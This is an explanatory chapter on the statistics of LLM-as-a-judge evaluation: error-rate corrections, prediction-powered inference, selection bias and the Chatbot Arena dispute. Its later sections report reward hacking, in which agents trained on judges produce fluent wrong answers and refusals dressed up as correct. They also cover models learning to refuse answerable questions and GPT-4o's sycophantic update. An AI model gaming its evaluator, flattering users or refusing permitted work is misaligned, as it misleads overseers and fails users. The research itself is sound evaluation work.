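In Kohli's study, weighting judges by their accuracy or estimating each judge's typical mistakes closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, at most. When all nine judges gave the same label on the main dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time, so if the manager uses a panel to decide which replies people should check, she should include a sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones.

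## Calculating how a judge's errors change the result, and correcting for them

Tests for bias show what kinds of mistake a judge makes, but the manager needs to know how those mistakes change the scores of A and B. She can calculate this from the judge's sensitivity (q₁), which is the share of truly acceptable replies that it accepts, and its specificity (q₀), which is the share of truly unacceptable replies that it rejects. She estimates both from a calibration set, a batch of replies that people and the judge have each labelled.

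### From the true share to the raw score

Suppose the help desk's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Of every 100 replies from A, 70 are acceptable, and the judge accepts 63 of them. It also accepts 9 of the 30 bad ones, so A's raw judge score is 72%. If θ is the true share of acceptable replies, the raw score p is on average

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

For B this gives 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 69%. Both scores are too high, and A's lead has shrunk from five points to three.

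The shrinkage is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

$$p = (1-q_0) + J\,\theta, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

J is the judge quality, which statisticians call Youden's J. Here it is 0.6. An agent with no acceptable replies would score 30%, a perfect agent would score 90%, and any true difference between two agents shrinks to 60% of its size. At J = 1 the judge is perfect. At J = 0 it accepts good and bad replies equally often, so its score contains no information about the agent. A negative J is less of a problem than it sounds. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because we can reverse its verdicts. (The proof assumes that judges err independently of one another, and equally often on good and bad replies.)

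With these error rates, the raw score is too high for any agent whose true share is below 75% and too low for any agent above it. An agent with a true share of 40% would score 54%, and one with a true share of 90% would score 84%.

A smaller gap takes more data to detect. Putting 72% and 69% into the earlier formula for absolute ratings gives about 4,850 conversations per agent, compared with 1,840 for annotators who make no mistakes. Judging that many is affordable because the judge's verdicts cost little.

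More data can't correct for a judge that treats the two agents differently. Suppose the judge is more lenient to B, perhaps because B's replies are longer, and accepts 50% of B's bad replies instead of 30%. B's raw score is then 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 76%, four points above A's. With 2,500 conversations per agent, the manager would have a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for the wrong agent. Even if the judge accepted only 39% of B's bad replies, the two raw scores would be equal, hiding A's lead.

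### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the manager knows q₁ and q₀, she can solve the formula for θ:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{J}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. (This is a different Lee from the one who calculated how many human judgments an evaluation needs.) For A, the correction gives (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 70%, which is right.

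In practice she has to estimate the error rates, and the correction magnifies any mistake in them because it divides by J. With n replies that only the judge has scored, and a calibration set of m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable replies, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

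The first term comes from chance in which replies the judge scored, and it is close to zero when n is large. The other two come from the calibration set and don't shrink when the judge scores more replies.

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 of A's replies, and people label another 300 and accept 210 of them. The corrected score has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The manager would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the share of the 300 labelled replies that people accepted, which has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

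Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction works better than human labels alone, assuming the judge can score an unlimited number of replies. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85%, and for an agent with A's true share they must reach about 87%. The researchers estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved an old model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

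Calibration sets also need to be larger than one might guess. Lee and colleagues mention a case where about 200 labels give a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is 0%, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. For A, an interval of that width takes more than 500 labels. Choosing the mix of good and bad replies to label helps a little, because the two error rates don't contribute equally to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample of each type, then calculating how many more of each to collect. For A, that would mean about 120 bad replies and 180 good ones, which lowers the standard deviation from 3.5 to 3.4 points.

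The correction works when calibration data are adequate. In simulations with the same error rates as the help desk's judge, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The researchers then estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. The intervals were again reliable, but at 18 to 27 points they were far too wide to separate A from B.

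Correcting the scores can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked the same six models 100 times, each time with a different random calibration set, and counted how often the order exactly matched the human ranking.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Correct order, raw scores | Correct order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
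| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already put the models in nearly the right order, so with a small calibration set the correction mostly added noise.

The method also works for ratings with more than two levels. The manager then needs a table, rather than two error rates, showing how often the judge gives each rating to replies that deserve a given rating. Estimating that table requires enough labelled examples at every level. In a simulation with six grades, the judge put 312 of 1,000 items in "weak accept" when 250 belonged there, and the correction brought the count to about 265.

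### Borrowing another agent's error rates

Calibrating the judge once, on A, and using the same error rates for every later agent saves the expense of new labels, but it makes the error worse if the judge is more lenient to B than to A. Applying A's rates to B's raw score gives (0.76 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 76.7%, so B's false lead grows from 4 points to 6.7. Applying B's own rates gives (0.76 + 0.5 − 1)/0.4 = 65%, which is B's true score.

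Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this mistake. If the manager scores agent B with error rates measured on agent A, the corrected score is wrong by

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_B\,(q_{1,B} - q_{1,A}) - (1-\theta_B)(q_{0,B} - q_{0,A})}{J_A}$$

Here the sensitivities are equal and the specificities differ by 0.2, so the bias is 0.35 × 0.2/0.6 = 11.7 points. Any method that uses shared error rates has to divide by J to undo the judge's shrinkage, and this division also enlarges the part of the gap caused by leniency.

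### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses them as direct evidence about the agent. People label a random sample of the agent's replies, and the manager compares their acceptance rate with the judge's on the same sample. She can then correct the judge's score on all the other replies without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge accepts 76% of B's labelled replies and people accept 65%, she subtracts 11 points from that score.

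A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human rate on labelled replies} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the rest} - \text{judge's rate on labelled replies})$$

For example, suppose people accept 72% of A's 300 labelled replies. The judge accepts 74% of those 300 but 72% of the 10,000 others, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many good replies. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 72 − 0.6 × 2 = 70.8%. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI estimate.

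Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the best λ is approximately the difference between two rates: how often a reply is truly acceptable when the judge accepts it, and how often when the judge rejects it. For A's replies, these rates are 87.5% and 25%, so the best λ is about 0.625, or slightly less if the judge has scored only a limited number of replies. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with this λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. They also prove that even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. For ratings on a longer scale, a more flexible model of how human ratings depend on the judge's can do better than a single multiplier.

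The table applies these methods to the help desk when the judge is lenient to B. In this case, people label 300 randomly chosen replies per agent, and the judge scores another 10,000 per agent. Agent A's true lead is 5 points.

| Method | Human labels | Average estimate of A's lead | Standard deviation | Chance of putting A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0 | −4.0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Rogan–Gladen, A's error rates for both | 300 | −6.7 | 1.2 | 0% |
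| Rogan–Gladen, each agent's own rates | 600 | about +5 | 6.6 | 77% |
| Human labels only | 600 | +5.0 | 3.8 | 90% |
| PPI | 600 | +5.0 | 3.6 | 91% |
| PPI++ | 600 | +5.0 | 3.3 | 94% |

The two methods with the smallest standard deviations always choose the wrong agent. Among the others, PPI++ is best, but most of its precision comes from the 600 human labels.

PPI++ is also much more precise when the judge is poor. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its errors grow without limit. With 300 labels for A and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 (J = 0.8), the standard deviation is 2.2 points for Rogan–Gladen and 1.7 for PPI++. If both rates are 0.6 (J = 0.2), it is 14 points for Rogan–Gladen and 2.6 for PPI++, about the same as with no judge.

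### Fiedler's simulations and exam questions

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true difference of 5 points to test how these methods behave when the judge's quality differs between models. When the judge's J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other, Rogan–Gladen intervals with shared error rates excluded the true difference too often even at moderate J, and did worse as J fell. In another set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and progressively higher for the other. Once the gap reached 0.3, the correction with shared error rates gave an estimate further from the true difference than the raw scores did. PPI++ intervals, which used labelled outputs from each model, stayed close to their nominal 95% coverage as J fell.

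The simulations satisfied the assumptions behind PPI++, so Fiedler also used real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Since MMLU-Pro has an answer key, Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set.

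Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points. The table shows the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
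| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, half of the calibration questions | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, all of the calibration questions | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw scores and the shared correction ranked the wrong model first, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3 (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (0.38 and 0.53), mainly because they rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value.

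The overshoot probably came more from the random split than from PPI++. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered about 81% of the calibration questions correctly and Qwen about 68%, a lead of nearly 13 points. With such weak judges, PPI++ stays close to the human labels (here, the answer key), so its estimate reflected this unusually large lead. A better judge would have shown that the calibration questions weren't typical.

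On the mathematics questions, Gemma 3's true lead was only 0.3 points. Neither judge's J differed significantly between the two models, yet the raw scores and the shared correction both gave Qwen a significant lead of 4 to 9 points. PPI++ was within about a point of the true difference. On the law questions, the raw comparison was right by accident, because the judge's errors for the two models cancelled out. Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct.

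The judges graded answers to exam questions rather than dialogue, and the set-up may have made them look worse than they were, because it counted a judge as wrong for rejecting bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. A help-desk judge with the returns policy in its prompt should have a higher J. But it can still be more accurate on one agent's conversations than on another's, and the shop has no answer key that would reveal the difference.

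### New messages and new agents

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator, while Fiedler prefers PPI++ with labels from each agent. They disagree largely because they worry about different changes between calibration and use.

A change in the share of acceptable replies can bias some corrections even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose people label A's replies in a week when a product recall brings many difficult messages. They accept only 50% of the replies, while the judge accepts 60%. The next month is normal, A is back at 70%, and the judge's raw score is 72%. Rogan–Gladen with the saved error rates gives the correct 70%. PPI subtracts the judge's 10-point excess in the recall week from 72% and gives 62%. PPI++ with λ = 0.6 is even further off, at 50 + 0.6 × (72 − 60) = 57%, because it relies more on the old labels. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen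 was the only one of five methods that remained unbiased when the true share changed in this way.

This result holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may not. Difficult messages could lead to subtler mistakes, which the judge would miss more often. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the error rates separately for different kinds of reply, such as short and long ones, then combining the results.

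Fiedler considers what happens when a new agent replaces an old one. Error rates measured on the old agent give a wrong correction if the judge is more lenient to the new one. PPI++ avoids this problem only because it requires labels from the new agent. Fiedler proves that if the manager reuses the old agent A's labels for the new agent B, and chooses λ so that the estimate would be unbiased if the judge's error rates were the same for both, then λ must be 1/J and PPI++ becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment doesn't contradict this, because its calibration votes came from each model's own comparisons.

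To choose between A and B, the manager should have people label a random sample of each agent's replies from the same batch that the judge scores. Then neither kind of change is a problem, and PPI++ is the better method. Rogan–Gladen makes more sense for tracking one agent from month to month between rounds of labelling.

She is unlikely to save labels by checking that the judge treats both agents alike and then using the same error rates for both. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between agents, but warns that an interval containing zero doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. At the help desk, J is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This difference is large enough to reverse the result, but with 300 labels per agent, a significance test would miss it about one time in four. Ruling out a harmful difference would take so many labels that she would have little reason to share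 the rates.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

When labels are scarce, estimated error rates can be implausible by chance. With only ten bad replies in the calibration set, a judge that normally rejects 70% of bad replies will reject five or fewer about 15% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with constrained maximum likelihood, which considers only error rates within set bounds. Within those bounds, the method finds the combination of true failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fits all the labels and verdicts together.

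The bounds come from the calibration set. By default they are 75% credible intervals, so each has a 75% chance of containing the true rate, given the labels. The intervals narrow as more labels are added. The researchers also tried grouping the replies by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group.

The tests used toxic comments and unsafe replies from an old model, Alpaca-7B. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and the version that groups by confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. A 9% reduction has the same effect as about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction the same effect as about 43% more, so the grouping seems to matter more than the bounds.

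If the bounds are wrong, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data the shop collects. With two 75% intervals, at least one will miss its true rate nearly half the time, although often by a small amount. Shen and colleagues show that a little bias can be worth accepting in a small sample because the estimate varies less, but unconstrained methods do better in a large sample. They haven't tested the method on comparisons between two agents, where unequal biases could matter more than in a single score.

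Sometimes the shop only needs to know whether an agent meets a fixed standard. For this, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the raw score. If the shop requires 65% of replies to be acceptable, the same formula as before gives the equivalent raw score for the help desk's judge on A, 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 69%. The adjusted pass mark is only as reliable as the estimated error rates.

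### How many human labels a judge can save

The benefit of a judge depends on how closely its verdicts correlate with people's. If the correlation is ρ and the judge can score as many replies as the manager likes, PPI++ needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels that people alone would need, where

$$\rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

For the help desk, ρ² is 0.375 for A and 0.20 for B. Detecting the five-point gap with PPI++ therefore takes about 1,320 human labels per agent instead of 1,840. Using the judge reduces human labeling by more than a quarter, which is useful, but the judge is far from replacing the annotators.

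In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose an agent gives 90 acceptable replies out of 100, and a judge is also right 90% of the time. If the judge's ten mistakes are all bad replies that it accepts, it accepts everything and saves no labels. At best, its ten mistakes are all good replies that it rejects. It then rejects 20 replies, only half of them bad, and the formula gives ρ² = 0.44, a saving of 44%. In general, if θ is the agent's share of acceptable replies and a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts is right equally often, the best-case saving is 1 − 1/(2θ). This approaches one half as θ approaches 100%, and is at most 29% when θ is 70%. Dorner and colleagues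 found that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The theorem matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It doesn't limit the help desk's judge, whose verdicts on A are right 84% of the time, while A's replies are acceptable 70% of the time. A model that would make a mediocre agent may still be a good judge, because checking a reply can be easier than writing one, especially with the returns policy at hand. Evidence from Lee and colleagues fits this. Their test of whether Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone is equivalent to checking whether ρ² exceeds one half, and GPT-4.1-mini passed it on AlpacaEval. A judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the task is easy enough.

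### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction in this section treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. If the annotators all miss the same fault, the correction will add their mistake to the judge's score.

In the earlier example, annotators who hadn't read the returns policy accepted 75% of A's replies and 80% of B's, because they missed B's false statements about returns. Suppose the judge has the policy and makes no mistakes, so its raw scores of 70% for A and 65% for B are correct. Compared with the annotators' labels, it still seems to reject good replies, with an apparent sensitivity of 70/75 = 0.93 for A and 65/80 = 0.81 for B. Rogan–Gladen divides the raw scores by these numbers and gives 75% and 80%. PPI and PPI++ give the same result on average. The corrected scores wrongly rank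 B above A, as the annotators' labels did.

The manager should therefore look at some of the replies on which the judge and the annotators disagree before she corrects anything. If the judge is often right, the manager needs better labels.

### What a report should state

Fiedler ends with a checklist for anyone who publishes results from a model judge. Applied to the help desk, it asks for the following:

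1. Whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method.
2. Whether the claim is about one agent's score or about a difference between two agents.
3. How many replies people labelled, from which agents, and whether the agents share error rates. Sharing needs a justification.
4. Confidence intervals, with the sources of chance they include, such as the choice of test replies, the choice of calibration replies and repeated runs of the judge. If both agents answered the same messages, the calculation should keep each pair of replies together.
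5. Sensitivity, specificity and J for each agent, with intervals.
6. The difference in J between the agents, with an interval.
7. A weaker claim if J is low or differs between the agents. Switching to whichever method gives the most welcome answer is not a solution.

It would also help to state who labelled the replies, what they could check and how the shop settled disagreements, since the correction can't be better than the labels. The report should also include the result from the human labels alone, so readers can see how much the judge added.

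If her samples were typical, the manager's main result would be a 5-point lead for A, with a 95% interval from −1 to 11, estimated with PPI++ from 300 labelled replies and 10,000 judged replies per agent. The human labels alone would give the same lead with an interval from −2 to 12. She would also report the raw scores, 72% for A and 76% for B, next to the judge's specificity, 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, so that a reader can see why the raw scores put B ahead.

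## Selecting or training agents on an evaluator's score

So far the manager has used evaluators to measure two finished agents. Developers also use evaluators' scores to choose which version of an agent to keep, or to train the agent. An evaluator that is accurate enough for one measurement can mislead in these uses, because selection and training tend to favor the versions it overrates.

### The best of twenty scores

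Suppose agent A's vendor writes twenty versions of its instructions, tests each on 200 conversations and keeps the version with the highest score. Suppose also that the changes make no difference, so every version gives acceptable replies 70% of the time, and that the annotators make no mistakes. The score of one version has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.24 percentage points. The highest of twenty such scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the vendor can expect a winning score of

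$$70 + 1.87 \times 3.24 \approx 76\%$$

The inflation grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of conversations:

| Versions tested | Expected best score, 200 conversations each | Expected best score, 2,000 conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 72.6% |

If B's vendor did the same with twenty versions that all had a true rate of 65%, the best would score about 71%, higher than A's true rate. So the manager should ask both vendors how many versions they tried. She can also score each winner again on new conversations, which removes the inflation because the new score doesn't depend on the luck that raised the first one.

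Real versions usually differ a little, so picking the best score does some good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much. If true quality and random error are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then

$$\text{expected true rate} = \text{mean} + (\text{score} - \text{mean}) \times \frac{\text{Var(true rates)}}{\text{Var(true rates)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

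If the twenty versions' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the fraction of the winner's apparent gain that is real is 4/(4 + 10.5), or 0.28. The winner would score about 77%, but its true rate would be about 72%, so the vendor would have gained about 2 points instead of the apparent 7.

Testing on new conversations doesn't remove a bias that the evaluator repeats. Suppose the model judge accepts 50% of the bad replies from one confidently written version, as it did for B in the earlier example, but only 30% of those from the other versions. If every version's true score is 70%, that version gets a raw score of 78% and the rest get 72%, and it will score 78% on any new batch too. To detect the bias, the manager would need people to check some of the new replies.

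Tuning a judge's prompt can produce the same selection effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until the judge exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, the same prompt produced exact matches 51.9% of the time.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large developers publish the best of many scores. The site let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names without publishing the results. In votes collected between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

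In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 57% win rate. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't fit this result. LMArena, the company behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the answer. LMArena's own simulation gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

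LMArena's figure is about right for variants that are equally good. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in the site's later policies, it would be about 25 points too high.

Singh's team also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the difference is noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. But this supports the researchers' argument, because a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from noise.

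*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's objections, separates this noise from real differences between variants. It argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable, but Arena's votes identify only the model its voters like best. If a variant wins because voters enjoy its chatty tone, new votes will favor it for the same reason.

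In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the publicly downloadable version from Hugging Face.

### Unequal access to data

Developers who test models on the site also receive the prompts that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

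To estimate how much training on Arena conversations helps, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with a different share of these conversations in the training data each time. They tested each version on the MMLU exam questions and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which a model judge compares the version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
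|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve its scores on the exam questions. LMArena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The researchers had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. The objection is reasonable, because a correlation measured on ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is better evidence that a model can be tuned to one benchmark than of how far it would rise on the leaderboard.

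### What the platform changed

The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. LMArena pointed out that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old rules hadn't made this clear.

According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 the site began discarding most copies of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. It also began giving less weight to pairings that appeared often, which widened the confidence intervals. By September, LMArena's policy (2025) explicitly allowed several variants of a model to be tested privately, and LMArena marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on it after its release.

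The site is now called Arena. The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers get the results of private tests privately. They can't stop a test of a public model. |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
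| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show under-tested models more often | Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Developers can therefore still test many variants and release one. New votes correct the part of the winner's score that came from luck, but only gradually if the site pools them with the private votes from testing. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the inflation from luck would remain. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires developers who launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. This would rule out a mismatch like Maverick's for those launches.

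### How training finds an evaluator's mistakes

Selection can only pick from versions that already exist. Training produces new replies, including kinds that the evaluator never met when people checked it. With reinforcement learning, it works roughly like this:

1. The agent writes several replies to the same message.
2. The evaluator scores each reply.
3. The training program adjusts the agent so that it becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones.
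4. The process repeats with thousands of other messages.

A reply can get a high score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and selecting or training agents on the score reinforces both kinds of reply. At first the agent has many real faults to correct, so its replies often improve. Later, more of the remaining gains in score come from the evaluator's mistakes. If a help-desk evaluator tends to give high scores to confident guesses about delivery dates, for example, the agent will make more of them.

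Training an agent on the judge's score also makes the judge's measured error rates out of date. Suppose that after training, 70% of agent A's replies are still good, but its bad replies have changed so that the judge accepts 70% of them instead of 30%. A's raw score rises from 72% to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84%. If the manager applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates, she gets (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 90%, which is even further from the true 70% than the raw score is.

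Gao and colleagues measured this process in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model (a model trained to predict which reply people prefer) in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its "gold" labels, then optimised an agent against those smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the agent writes *n* replies and the reward model picks one. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

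They described the gold score, R, as a function of how far the agent had moved from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the agent's replies have changed. α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the evaluator's mistakes reduce them. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the replies worse. The curve, fitted with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

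Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Random error can't fully explain the fall in the gold score, because under the earlier formula for such error, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in training methods that have no separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not eliminate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model.

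### Training against a model judge

Newer experiments use a prompted language model as the judge and check the results against known answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a judge without the answer key marked correct. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, on 200 problems not used in training.

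| Judge used in training | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges did less damage, but none produced a detectable improvement. For the 0.5B model, the judge may not be the reason, because rewarding correct answers didn't clearly help it either. The 1.5B model is the better test because its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers. It didn't detectably rise when a judge gave the rewards. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent. In one, every step was right until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

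In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own answers and trained it on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou deliberately stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, it got most problems right, and the gap between the share it accepted and the share that were correct was only 9 to 13 points. This gap can't exceed the share of bad answers, so an agent like A, with 30% bad replies, could be overrated by at most 30 points.

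Most conversations have no answer key, unlike mathematics problems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, the results resembled those of 2022. The agents got nearly perfect scores from the judge used to train them, but their scores from the gold standard fell.

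When agents were trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold standard's scores rose too. But the researchers read about 100 replies from one agent and found that in every one it had refused the request and added text that made the refusal look correct. This agent, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, also won about 90% of comparisons on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts, where the judge was GPT-4.1. So two strong judges that took no part in its training rated the agent highly, and only people reading the replies noticed the problem. The gold standard wasn't fully independent, since the small judges had learned from its reasoning, but GPT-4.1 had no such connection.

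A judge that rejects correct answers can also change how an agent behaves. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge rejected answers of that kind. A jury of judges didn't help when its members made the same error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Scores from people can cause the same problem, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

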